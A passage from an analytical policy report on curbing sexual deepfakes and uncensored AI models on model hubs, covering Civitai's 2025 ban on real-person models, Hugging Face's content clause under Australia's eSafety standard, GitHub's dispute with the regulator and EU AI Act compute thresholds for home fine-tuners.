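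The paper doesn't give the number of demos or the error rate, so the trial shows that the method can work but not how well. The program has to use an arbitrary cut-off to decide whether two faces match. It can miss pictures that sexualise someone without removing her clothes, and it can't detect a demo that creates pictures of a celebrity from a name alone, because there is no original picture to compare. It tests running demos, so it would not find the stored LoRAs that Transformer reported.

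Hugging Face would also have to decide what to do with the demos it flagged. Many would probably be general-purpose image editors that people also use to restore old photographs or remove backgrounds. Deleting them all would punish authors for an ability that came with the model. The company could instead require authors to add an output filter and suspend demos that fail a second test. Adding a filter is a small and specific duty for an individual author. Stable Diffusion already has one, and most of the few authors in the audit who checked their output used it.

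### Political pressure and the sale to Nvidia

Soon after the audit, France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the police service that takes reports of illegal online content (Loupia, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, 30 July 2026).

Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress, wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, the same day. She asked how the company reviewed demos before they became public, how it handled requests that broke its rules, and how someone could report a tool that had produced sexual images of them. She also asked how many tools it had identified as capable of making such images, and how many it had removed or otherwise acted against.

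Those last two numbers would help show whether Hugging Face enforces its policy only when a journalist complains. The letter set a deadline of 20 August 2026 but did not threaten a penalty for missing it.

Two weeks after that deadline, Nvidia announced it had agreed to buy Hugging Face. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised the site would continue to support open models "from every model builder". He also said Nvidia could help improve safety and model evaluation, but he gave no details and did not mention content moderation. Nvidia has an interest in keeping the site permissive, since it sells the chips on which many people run open models and is the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face. But a scandal over sexual deepfakes could damage Nvidia's much larger business.

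Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the deal should close in the first half of 2027. On that timetable, Nvidia did not yet own Hugging Face when the modified GLM-5.3 was removed in October. The content policy had not changed by 21 October, seven weeks after the announcement. A single removal is also weak evidence of stricter enforcement, especially as Stokel-Walker could still find similar models on the site in November.

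## Did Civitai's ban on models of real people change what users did?

In May 2025 Civitai banned every model of a real person, including those that nobody used for sexual images, whereas Hugging Face mostly judges models one at a time. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, and thousands of them soon turned up on Hugging Face. The ban clearly changed what people could find on Civitai, but it is much harder to tell whether they made or used fewer models of real people overall.

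### Bounties and Buzz

Civitai opened in 2022, and by November 2024 it had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). Most of the models users shared were LoRAs and similar add-ons. Users could also generate pictures on the site, paying in Buzz, an on-site currency that cost $1 per 1,000. They tipped model makers in Buzz too. A leaderboard ranked the people who made models of celebrities.

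In 2023 Civitai added bounties, which let users describe a model or picture they wanted and offer Buzz to whoever made the best one. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported that many early bounties were for models or pictures of celebrities and influencers, nearly all women. At least one was for a private person with no significant presence online.

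Ghosh and colleagues, at Indiana University and Stanford, collected 4,847 bounties posted between 15 October 2023 and 30 January 2025. They classed a bounty as adult if Civitai had rated any of its sample pictures R or higher, which includes partial nudity and graphic violence. They used GPT-4.1 to sort the remaining bounties by subject and to identify further adult requests from their wording. They also used it to find real people in the bounties already classed as adult, but only from the titles and descriptions, because it would not process very explicit pictures. A researcher then checked every request that GPT-4.1 had marked as depicting a real person.

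About 62% of the bounties asked for a LoRA, and 48% were for adult content. Real people were the subject of 323 bounties (6.7%), and 289 of those asked for a woman. Only 24 of the 323 were openly adult, but that count does not reliably show how requesters used the results. GPT-4.1 would also have missed an adult bounty that identified its subject only by a photograph.

Makers earned little from bounties. Adult bounties paid an average of $6.00 and others $5.30, though some requesters arranged extra payments in the comments.

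In August 2024, Civitai banned bounties for real people but still allowed the models. Requests continued, and some old ones were still online when Ghosh and colleagues wrote their paper, after the wider ban of May 2025. Civitai also displayed a notice on some of these bounties saying that it permitted only non-sexual pictures of the person. The notice appeared on 86% of the non-adult bounties for real people, but on only 14 of the 24 adult ones. The study shows that enforcement was incomplete, but it doesn't compare the number of requests before and after August 2024, so it can't show whether the rule deterred anyone.

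### Two counts of models of real people

Civitai's old rules forbade sexual pictures of real people on the site but let users share models that could produce them. As Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) explain in *Deepfakes on Demand*, an uploader broke no rule as long as the sample pictures weren't explicit.

Two research teams counted models of real people on Civitai shortly before the ban. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, analysed the records of 40,630,560 images and 231,252 models that users had posted by 19 January 2025. In those records, 33,804 add-on models, about 15% of all models, were flagged as depicting a "person of interest". A team at the Oxford Internet Institute counted 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity".

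The two totals are reassuringly close. But both depend on labels in Civitai's records, so neither would include a model of a real person that nobody had labelled.

| | Wagner and Cetinic | Hawkins and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How they identified the models | Civitai's "person of interest" flag | Uploaders' "Celebrity" tag |
| Models of real people | 33,804 | 34,439 |
| Who they depict | 8,243 people identified, most often actors | 97 of the 100 most downloaded depict women |
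| Use | Not counted for these models | 14.9 million downloads |
| Makers | Not counted for these models | 2,804 accounts, one of which posted 975 models |

Wagner and Cetinic identified the people depicted by giving the models' names and tags to three language models, and kept a result only if at least two agreed on the person's name and country. This method works only for people with a public record, so it would have missed private individuals. The Oxford team, however, did find models of little-known people, including someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

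Tips can't have been much of a motive for most makers. The "Celebrity" models had received about 1.5 million Buzz in total, or roughly $1,500, which is about four cents per model. Almost half the accounts had posted only one of these models.

The number of models was also growing quickly. Users uploaded nearly 2,400 "Celebrity" models in December 2024, and uploads had jumped in August, when a new image model called Flux came out. If uploads across all sites had only stopped growing after the ban, that could still have been a reduction compared with what would have happened without it.

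### Why Civitai banned them

The ban was one of several changes within a few months:

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 23 April | Civitai bans several kinds of sexual content, stops people earning money from content showing real people and makes that content harder to find |
| 22 May | Civitai's card processor withdraws, and Civitai announces that it will remove all models and images of real people |
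| July | 404 Media finds more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face |
| 25 July | Civitai closes to visitors from the UK |
| 30 July | Civitai withdraws Stability AI's core models from its image generator |

The evidence that payment companies caused the ban is unusually specific. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that the April rules had already followed pressure from these companies. Civitai warned users in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that they would soon be unable to buy Buzz or memberships by card, then added that the processor had left a day early.

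Civitai meant the ban to attract a replacement payment partner. Its *Policy Update* (2025) describes the ban as "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and gives a deadline that same week. This is the company's own account, and it had a reason to blame outsiders for a decision that would anger its users. Still, the partners' requirement and the deadline explain the timing better than anything else on record.

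The announcement also cites two new laws, the US Take It Down Act and the EU's AI Act. President Trump had signed the Take It Down Act that week, but it covers intimate images rather than models, and platforms did not have to comply with its takedown rules until May 2026. A cautious company might act early, but the law alone doesn't explain why Civitai had to finish within days.

Press reports probably had a less direct effect. 404 Media had been writing about sexual deepfakes on Civitai since 2023. It says that on the day it published one investigation, Civitai began blocking prompts on its image generator that combined celebrities' names with sexual terms. Such coverage could embarrass a payment company as well as Civitai, but there is no public evidence of what persuaded the processors.

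The ban that Civitai's payment partners required covers any depiction of a real person, not only sexual images. The announcement gives the example of Harrison Ford as Indiana Jones. The ban also removed models that people might use for satire, including two of Vladimir Putin. Civitai said it was working on ways to verify consent, which might eventually let some models return.

### Where the models went

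Using data from Wagner and Cetinic, 404 Media reported that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. That is far more than either team had counted in the winter. If users had kept uploading about 2,400 a month, the total would have reached roughly 46,000 by late May. Faster growth or unlabelled models could account for the rest.

Civitai gave uploaders a short period to retrieve their files. Weeks earlier, also in May, other users had started an archiving effort on the chat service Discord after Civitai indicated that payment companies were forcing it to change its rules. By July the group had hundreds of members, and someone had written a program for copying models from Civitai to Hugging Face in batches.

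The 5,000 or so models found on Hugging Face are about a tenth of those deleted. Most were probably new to the site, because in late 2024 the Oxford team had found only 197 models of real people among the Stable Diffusion and Flux models on Hugging Face, compared with 1,884 on Civitai, though it left out models with few downloads. The number of deleted models that still exist must be higher than 5,000, because that figure excludes other sites and copies people had saved on their own computers.

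A tenth of the models could also account for more than a tenth of the demand. In the Oxford data, the 100 most popular models, about 0.3% of the total, received nearly 10% of the downloads. If the archivists saved popular models first, users lost less than the number of deletions suggests.

The copies were harder to find, however. Their uploaders gave them names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for an actress's name would not bring them up. Users had to look up the deleted model on a separate archive website and follow a link to the copy. That is a small inconvenience for someone who knows about the archive, but people who used to come across such models while browsing Civitai might never look for it.

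Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, studied this kind of archiving on a larger scale. They searched eight hubs for image models whose makers advertised them for purposes that at least one major hub prohibits or restricts, and found 23,947 by the end of May 2026. Three quarters were for sexual content. One of the eight hubs, CivArchive, is an index of links to model files stored on other sites. It listed 997 models that Civitai had removed but people could still download.

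Many of the files behind CivArchive's links were on Hugging Face, where 424 accounts had uploaded 3,820 of them. Most of the folders had no description, which makes them hard for moderators to spot, but Hugging Face could examine 424 accounts by hand.

The same study found a huge increase in CivArchive entries on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai's first set of new rules. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a migration away from Civitai. But a few people running a program to copy older models in bulk could equally have caused it, since all of CivArchive's models came from elsewhere. The increase therefore doesn't show that makers moved, and many may have kept posting on Civitai.

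The number of new harmful models on Civitai hardly changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May, but these counts are almost no help in judging the ban on models of real people. The ban took effect in the last days of May, and most of these models contained sexual content that didn't depict anyone real. The researchers also collected data up to a year later, when models that Civitai had deleted would no longer have appeared in its search results.

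The study's keyword search identified only 935 of the 23,947 models as depicting real people, but it could easily have missed a file called "Test model". The difference between this figure and the earlier count of 34,000 is therefore not good evidence that 97% had gone.

### What users did next

Some evidence comes from forums where people discuss making sexual images of real women. For *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) collected 282,154 comments from a long-running discussion on the anonymous message board 4chan, and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit forums. The material dates from 9 June to 21 November 2025.

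On 4chan, mentions of LoRAs, models and other tools rose briefly in July and August. The researchers suggest that users were moving there from Civitai. But their data begin 18 days after the ban was announced, so they can't show how often people mentioned these tools beforehand. The June total also covers only 22 days of comments, so it would be lower than July's even if people had mentioned the tools just as often.

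In a July comment, one user who couldn't find LoRAs of two particular women explained that people had been making new celebrity LoRAs privately since the ban. The ban had made LoRAs of those women harder for that user to find, at least for a while. Others shared guides with links to 156 LoRAs of 141 female celebrities. They distributed these LoRAs as torrents, which users download from each other's computers instead of from a hub.

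The guides also taught people to train their own models. In November, a user who had followed one claimed to have made LoRAs "of every girl I know". Hawkins and colleagues report that someone with a powerful home computer can train a LoRA of a person in about 15 minutes from as few as 20 photographs. A hub can't delete a model that its maker never uploads. The ban may have pushed some people to learn a skill that they could use on women they knew, although the forum data don't show how often this happened.

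Only 62 of 17,702 requests for images on the forum received a reply that the researchers counted as fulfilling them. (Their software missed some replies, so the real number is probably higher.) This suggests that many people wanted such images but couldn't make them, and they are the people most likely to be affected when ready-made models disappear.

They had other options, though. Medeiros and colleagues found that users of the Reddit forums promoted 54 commercial "nudifier" apps, often in return for free credits.

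Civitai's closest rivals were not always an alternative. Tensor.Art also announced restrictions on pornographic and celebrity models, and 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* attributes them to similar pressure from payment companies. When several sites depend on the same few payment companies, a user who leaves one may find similar rules at the next. Hugging Face and torrents were more useful alternatives because people could share files there for free.

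Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, argue that obstacles like these reduce harm even when determined people can get round them. They point out that DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI kept on its own servers, did not, as far as they know, lead to large-scale sexual deepfakes, whereas the openly released Stable Diffusion did. This supports the general idea, but DALL-E 2's users never had the model's files, while Civitai's users had already downloaded models of real people almost 15 million times.

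The ban probably reduced casual use and affected committed users much less. This conclusion is based on how much harder the models became to find, not on any measurement of use.

### Did activity on Civitai fall by 20%?

*Peaks, Policies, and Patterns*, an article by a Civitai model maker, claims that image generation on the site fell by about 20% after the new rules. The figure counts only the images people generated each day with the model maker's own "slider" LoRAs, which adjust things like lighting and realism and don't depict real people.

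The figures are also slightly inconsistent. The author reports a peak of 245,739 pictures on 24 April and about 180,638 a day by early June, a fall of 26%, not 20%. Any series measured from its peak is likely to decline, and this decline began by 8 May, two weeks before the ban.

The same author's follow-up, *Beyond the Peak* (2025), covers the whole site. It reports that users published 12% fewer generated pictures in the first four days of July than the average for the same days of March to June. Four days is a very short period, and it included the American Independence Day holiday. The March to June average also mixes months from before and after the ban.

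Even with a perfect count of activity on Civitai, it would be hard to isolate the effect of the ban, because the site lost card payments on the day it announced the ban. People who couldn't buy Buzz by card would have generated fewer pictures even without the ban. Stability AI's change of policy caused another disruption at the end of July. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) explains that Stability AI had prohibited the use of its models for sexually explicit content.

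According to Wagner and Cetinic, Civitai restricted access from the UK on 25 July. No one has published a measurement of what British users did afterwards, either. Comparing British and foreign users before and after that date could show the effect of losing the whole site, but little about the effect of the ban on models of real people, because Civitai had announced their removal two months earlier.

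### What a sound estimate would need

A good study would start with monthly download figures for models of real people, added up across every major site, from well before May 2025 until well after it. It would need more than Civitai's figures because a fully enforced ban reduces downloads there to zero by definition, even if every user goes elsewhere.

The study would also need a comparison group that faced the same payment problems and changes in technology but not the ban. Models of fictional characters are the obvious candidate, since they were popular on Civitai and mostly stayed legal there. If R is monthly downloads of real-person models across all sites and F is the same for fictional characters, the ban's effect can be estimated from

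(R after ÷ R before) ÷ (F after ÷ F before).

As an invented example, if R fell from 600,000 to 300,000 while F fell from 2 million to 1.6 million, the ratios would be 0.5 and 0.8. Dividing 0.5 by 0.8 gives 0.625, so the ban would account for a fall of 37.5%, and the raw fall of 50% would overstate its effect.

The comparison could understate the ban's effect, because people who left Civitai over it might also stop downloading models of fictional characters. A fall in LoRA downloads also need not mean fewer victims. Kamachee and colleagues describe newer tools that can turn one ordinary photograph into a sexual video, so some users may no longer want a LoRA.

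The existing data fall well short of this. The Oxford team's monthly upload series ends in December 2024, the bounty data end in January 2025, and the forum data start in June. Wang and colleagues' series runs through the ban, but it contains few models of real people and omits deleted models unless CivArchive had indexed them. None of these sources tracks downloads of the same models from Civitai to other sites.

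Researchers could fill part of the gap by searching other hubs every month for the deleted models. Civitai identifies each file by a fingerprint, a string of characters calculated from the file's contents, so an exact copy keeps its fingerprint even if someone renames it. 404 Media says that Wagner and Cetinic have the fingerprints of the deleted models. The searches could show how many of the 50,000 models remain on those hubs and how often people download them. They would miss torrents, altered files and any LoRA that someone trained at home and kept.

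## Can a regulator bind uploaders through a hub's terms of service?

Civitai changed its rules because it needed a payment partner. In Australia, the change is required by law. Since 22 December 2024, a standard from the online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, has required hubs to include a safety duty in their contracts with people who upload models. The regulator doesn't have to identify uploaders because it deals only with the hub. Hugging Face has adopted the duty, but there is little sign that it has enforced the duty against anyone.

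### What the standard covers

eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) applies to most websites and apps other than social networks and messaging services. A service can be based anywhere, but the standard applies only so far as people in Australia use it.

The standard calls hubs "model distribution platforms". A service belongs in this category if one of its purposes is making machine learning models available and it allows users to upload them, so Hugging Face clearly qualifies.

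The duty on uploaders covers two kinds of material. One is child sexual exploitation material, a broader term than CSAM that includes exploitative descriptions of anyone who appears to be a child. The other is pro-terror material, which includes instructions for carrying out a terrorist act. Both can be text, so the duty can apply to an uncensored text model as well as to an image LoRA. The duty doesn't cover sexual images of adults made without their consent, or help with hacking.

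Hubs have lighter obligations than companies that run AI image generators. If a generator can produce illegal or pornographic material, the company must have systems to prevent it from producing child sexual exploitation material, unless existing controls already make the risk of misuse negligible. These stricter rules do not apply to a hub merely because visitors can run models on its site, so they appear not to cover Hugging Face's Spaces.

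Original developers can have even fewer duties. eSafety's *Phase 1 Industry Standards Regulatory Guidance* (2024) puts companies that supply models for other businesses to build on in the lowest risk tier. But if such a company uploads a model to a hub, it has the same duty there as a hobbyist.

### From the standard to the uploader

Section 13(3)(a) says what a hub's terms must require. For every model uploaded through an account, the account holder must have taken "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that people will use it to generate either kind of material. The duty passes from the regulator to the uploader like this:

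| Who has the duty | What they must do | What can happen if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Hub | Put the duty in its terms, with the right to remove models and suspend or close accounts | A court can impose a penalty of up to A$49.5 million |
| Account holder | Take appropriate steps for each model | The hub can remove the model or close the account |
| Hub, once it knows of a breach | Use its rights against the account holder "in an appropriate way" | A court can impose a penalty of up to A$49.5 million |

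According to eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards* (2025), the maximum penalty for breaking a standard is 30,000 penalty units for an individual and five times that for a corporation. At A$330 a unit, that is A$9.9 million and A$49.5 million. The individual maximum applies to people who provide a regulated service themselves. Someone who merely uploads a LoRA to a hub owes nothing to the Australian government under this section and risks losing only their model and account. The hub faces the large penalty and is more likely to be able to pay it.

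Under section 15(4), a hub that learns that someone has used a model to make either kind of material must take appropriate action, such as limiting access to the model, even if the uploader has done nothing wrong. The hub must also close the accounts of people who repeatedly break its rules on such material and prevent them from opening new ones, which is difficult if it doesn't know who they are. It must give users a way to complain, investigate complaints promptly and tell complainants the result.

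Several of these duties begin only when the hub becomes aware of a problem, so a hub could reduce its duties by not looking for problems. Prodigy's rivals had a similar incentive in the 1990s. Under British law, a host's liability also depends largely on knowledge, because hosts are protected if they promptly remove illegal material once they know about it. The Australian standard partly counters this incentive by requiring hubs to have systems that deter and disrupt misuse. eSafety suggests blocking certain search terms, showing warnings and looking for signs that a banned user has returned.

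In court, the hub would have to produce evidence of what it did about a known breach. That could encourage it to remove lawful models when in doubt. But eSafety generally pursues systemic failures, so a hub is unlikely to face a penalty for misjudging one LoRA.

### Hugging Face's new clause

In November 2025, eSafety (2025) announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms after the regulator raised concerns about the company's compliance. Australians had downloaded models from hubs such as Hugging Face and used them to make child sexual exploitation material, some of it depicting real children and survivors of abuse. The announcement doesn't include the number of cases.

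The new clause is in the site's content policy. As ConductAtlas recorded it in August 2026, anyone uploading content "must take appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that it could be used to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. The clause covers "any content", so it goes further than the standard, which required such a duty only for models.

eSafety says the change applies to all account holders. If so, a regulator in one country altered the contract of every Hugging Face user. The quoted wording has no geographical limit, but ConductAtlas labels the clause as a duty on Australian users, which leaves some doubt about its reach. The date of the change is also unclear, because the policy still carries the date 10 April 2025, seven months before the announcement. Hugging Face may have added the clause without updating the date.

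Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) already made its policies binding on users and let the company remove files or close accounts at will, so it didn't need the clause to act against uploaders. The bigger change is that Australian law now requires the company to use those powers when it knows that an uploader has broken the clause.

Under the 2022 terms, users also agree to cover the company's losses from content they post. Hugging Face could conceivably try to use this clause to recover an Australian penalty from an uploader. But the terms appear to cap a free user's liability at $50, except in cases such as recklessness or criminal misconduct, and few hobbyists could pay a penalty meant for a corporation.

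### What would count as "appropriate steps" for a LoRA?

Under the standard, whether a measure is appropriate depends on how far it would reduce the risk and whether it is proportionate, taking into account "the scale and reach of the service". This test suits a company deciding how much to spend on moderation, but it is harder to apply to an individual uploader, whose LoRA may have ten downloads on a site with millions of users.

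eSafety advises companies that run AI services to put safeguards on the training data, users' requests and the output. A LoRA's maker controls only the training data, because the requests and output are on other people's computers. Sensible steps might therefore include:

- leaving out all photographs of children, including childhood photographs of an adult subject;
- avoiding names, tags and sample pictures that advertise a youthful appearance;
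- checking in ordinary, clothed portraits that the model draws its subject as an adult;
- providing a contact address and withdrawing the model after a credible report of misuse.

The maker can't safely test the model by asking it for abusive pictures, since making them is a crime in many countries.

The appropriate level of care would vary with the LoRA. One that adjusts lighting probably needs none of these steps, while one trained for pornography needs more. eSafety likewise treats AI services that companies have fine-tuned for sexual material as higher risk. For a LoRA of a real child, even one made from innocent family photographs, not publishing it may be the only effective step, because a user could combine it with a pornographic LoRA.

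Uncensored text models are hard to reconcile with the clause, because removing refusals raises the risk that uploaders must minimise. Someone who fine-tunes a model could try to keep its refusals of requests involving child abuse and terrorism, but abliteration suppresses refusals in general. Read strictly, the clause could therefore forbid most abliterated models. Hugging Face evidently doesn't apply it that way, since thousands of uncensored models were still on the site in July 2026.

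A strict reading would also cause trouble for redistributors. Because the duty applies to each upload, it would heavily burden a bulk converter such as RichardErkhov. Redistributors might be able to rely on the original maker's precautions, but the makers of many uncensored models may have taken none.

Leaving the wording open is defensible, because a fixed list of precautions would soon be out of date, and one written for image models would make little sense for text. But a hobbyist can't ask a legal department what "appropriate" means. Without examples, careless makers can claim they did enough, and conscientious ones may do more than they need to.

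### GitHub's objections

GitHub resisted when the regulator, eSafety, tried to apply the same standard to it. Emails that eSafety later released show that in May 2025 it told GitHub that the site was a model distribution platform and that its terms probably lacked the required duty on uploaders. eSafety also questioned whether GitHub was acting on known misuse, citing Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model that people had reportedly used to make CSAM and whose training data had included some. eSafety believed the same model, or substantially the same one, was still available on GitHub.

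GitHub replied that distributing models was not one of its purposes. It blocks ordinary files larger than 100 mebibytes, and its separate system for large files has a limit of 2 to 5 gibibytes. GitHub argued that people mostly use the site for code and documentation, often with links to models stored elsewhere.

These limits are less of an obstacle than GitHub suggested. Many LoRAs are small enough to upload as ordinary files, and some compressed text models would fit within the limit for large files. On 5 June the regulator made a similar point and added that users could split a model into several files. It argued that it was irrelevant whether GitHub was "ill-suited" to uploads, because the standard's test is only whether a site allows them. Making models available also need only be "a" purpose of the site, and the regulator thought GitHub Models, GitHub's own catalogue of AI models, was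 enough to show that it was.

The regulator also argued, less convincingly, that "models" included supporting code and code for using models hosted elsewhere. The standard treats such material as part of a hub's service, but it mentions models and their "associated content and materials" separately, and the duty on uploaders applies to "each model". Someone who uploads only a program for running models probably would not have that duty. If they did, the duty could apply to many of the applications that 10a Labs found on GitHub.

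In a further, undated reply, GitHub said that users couldn't upload anything to its model catalogue and that the models there had content filters nobody could switch off. It also argued that it met the definition of a social media service. If it does, a separate industry code would apply to GitHub instead of the standard, because a social media service can't also be a designated internet service.

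GitHub's practical objection was that it couldn't detect misuse because it didn't run users' models. This is a fair point about the limits of what any hub can achieve, but it doesn't excuse GitHub from putting a duty in its terms or acting on reported misuse.

The emails don't show how the dispute ended. GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy, in place in May 2026, bans projects that are "designed for" or encourage making CSAM, terrorist content or sexual images of people without their consent. GitHub doesn't expressly require uploaders to take precautions in this policy, its *Acceptable Use Policies* or its *Child Sexual Exploitation or Abuse* policy. The regulator may have accepted GitHub's existing rules, since the standard doesn't prescribe exact wording, or the two may still disagree.

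GitHub's rule is broader in one respect, because it protects adults from non-consensual sexual images. But the Australian duty was also written to cover someone who carelessly publishes a dangerous model, whom GitHub's rule could miss because it depends on what a project is for or encourages.

### Has Hugging Face enforced the clause?

Neither Hugging Face nor the regulator appears to have publicly linked any model removal or account closure to the clause. One known removal might have been made under it, that of the LoRA with a teenage-looking likeness of an actress. But the LoRA may have disappeared before the November announcement, and Transformer had already reported it to the company. The modified GLM-5.3 that Hugging Face took down in October 2026 was advertised for hacking, which the clause doesn't cover.

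Other evidence is also inconclusive. AI Forensics found few safeguards in the site's demos eight months after the announcement, though most of the sexual requests it recorded didn't target children. In March 2026, eSafety still warned in its public guide, *Hugging Face*, that users had reportedly uploaded models for non-consensual material. But parts of the guide were clearly written before December 2025, so the warning may be older than the new clause.

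The standard allows the regulator to demand compliance reports from hubs, so it could ask Hugging Face how many models it had removed under the clause, how many accounts it had closed and how quickly it had responded to complaints. The regulator would also need comparable figures from before the change to tell whether enforcement had increased. For now, there is good evidence that the regulator changed a contract, but almost none that uploaders behave differently.

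### The company that left Australia

The November announcement also reported that a UK-based company that ran three "nudify" services had blocked Australian users after eSafety warned it on 2 September 2025. This result was more tangible, but it concerned a business rather than people who upload models. eSafety's *Formal Warning* (2025) found that the company had failed to prevent its tools from generating child sexual exploitation material or to detect abusive output automatically. According to eSafety, the services received about 100,000 visits a month from Australia and had advertised features for undressing "any girl" and creating images of schoolgirls.

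It could do so because it ran the tools itself, whereas a LoRA's maker can't withdraw copies that Australians have already downloaded.

Even this result was partly temporary. According to eSafety (2026), a new owner had relaunched the three services by May 2026 with age checks and other safety measures. Age checks can keep children from using a nudify service, but they don't stop an adult from uploading a picture of a child or of a woman who hasn't consented.

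Some users had probably moved to other services in the meantime. In the same announcement, the regulator said it had ordered another popular nudify service to comply with separate rules on age-restricted material. Australian traffic to that service had risen sharply over the previous six months, roughly the period since the three others withdrew, and reached nearly 40,000 visits a month by March. The regulator didn't give the earlier figure, so the number of people who switched is unknown. The service's provider, based in Argentina, had not replied when the regulator contacted it earlier.

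## Do laws on AI developers cover a person who fine-tunes at home?

Australia's standard puts a duty on uploaders through their contract with a hub. The EU and several American states have laws that apply directly to developers of AI models, and the EU's can apply to private individuals. But almost nobody who fine-tunes a model at home has duties under these laws, because they apply only above certain amounts of computing, and a hobbyist's changes use far less.

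### When a modifier becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on their providers. A provider can be an individual (a "natural person"), including one who lives outside the EU or gives the model away. The Act's preamble states that fine-tuning a general-purpose model can produce a new one, but the Act doesn't specify how large a change this takes.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic calculations a computer performs) and it can produce language, or pictures or video from a written description. The Stack reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the 10²³ threshold and another 126 that might be.

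Under the EU AI Act, someone who modifies another party's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models, and the Act presumes it in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission treats a modification that used more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indicator of significant change.

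If a modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) if it doesn't.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the one-third rule applies only to downstream actors. If Mistral trains its own model further, it is still the same model, but the same training by Dolphin's maker could in principle create a new one. Someone who builds a model on commission isn't its provider if the client puts it on the market. A hub also isn't the provider of models that users develop and upload, so the EU's fines would fall on the uploader, whereas Australia's penalty falls on the hub.

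The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The one-third figure is only an indicator, so a smaller modification could still count. Removing the refusals from a model with systemic risk might well change that risk significantly, even if it took little computing. But the European Commission's *General FAQ*, which still gave the one-third rule in April 2026, says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they exceed that figure. A hobbyist below it has little reason to expect action from the Commission.

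### How far below the threshold is a home fine-tune?

For many large language models, the European Commission accepts this estimate of training computing:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of operations, P is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. If the model trains on the same text twice, the tokens count twice.

A developer might train a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. A hobbyist might then fine-tune it on 10 million tokens, roughly the length of a hundred novels.

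| | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Threshold | One third of the original | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Home fine-tune | 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ |

The fine-tune uses 1/500,000 of the computing needed to reach the threshold. The hobbyist would have to train the model on 5 trillion tokens to reach it. On a graphics card that performs 50 trillion operations a second, the fine-tune would take less than three hours. Reaching the threshold would take about 150 years, and reaching the lower fallback value would take about 21.

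Training a LoRA of a real person falls similarly far below the threshold. One of the Commission's examples is an image model with a billion weights, which took about 10²³ operations to train. At the same assumed speed, the 15 minutes of training that Hawkins and colleagues describe would take 4.5 × 10¹⁶ operations. The threshold for that image model, a third of its original training compute, is more than 700,000 times higher.

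Abliteration and merging use even less compute. For example, averaging two models with 8 billion weights each takes about 16 billion (1.6 × 10¹⁰) operations.

Merging models complicates this, because the Commission counts all the training behind a model when it assesses systemic risk, including the training of any models merged into it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) had already concluded from the Act's preamble that fine-tuning probably counts towards this total. Merging two separately trained models that each took 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train would bring the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵, above the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

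It is unclear whether the person who merged them would then be the provider, because the one-third rule is based on the computing used for the modification itself. The guidelines also don't explain how to count training that the two models share, such as when both are fine-tunes of the same base model. This is unlikely to matter for the small models most hobbyists use, but it could for someone who merges very large ones.

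### The duties of a modifier who crosses the threshold

If a modifier did become a provider, most of the duties would cover only the modification. They depend on the type of model and its licence:

| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary model, free and open-source | Model with systemic risk, any licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document the change for regulators and for developers who use the model | Yes | No | Yes |
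| Adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the new training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risk | No | No | Yes |

None of these duties would require the provider of an ordinary model to preserve the model's refusals. Someone who used enough computing power to cross the threshold could publish an uncensored model under an open licence, along with a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, and still comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

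The duties for systemic risk are much heavier. The provider would have to notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties suit a company that runs its model on its own servers. Protecting the weights from theft makes little sense once anyone can download them, and a hobbyist would seldom hear about incidents on other people's computers.

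Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Few individuals could pay anything close to €15 million, so the judgment-proof problem applies here too.

### Free releases, open licences and personal use

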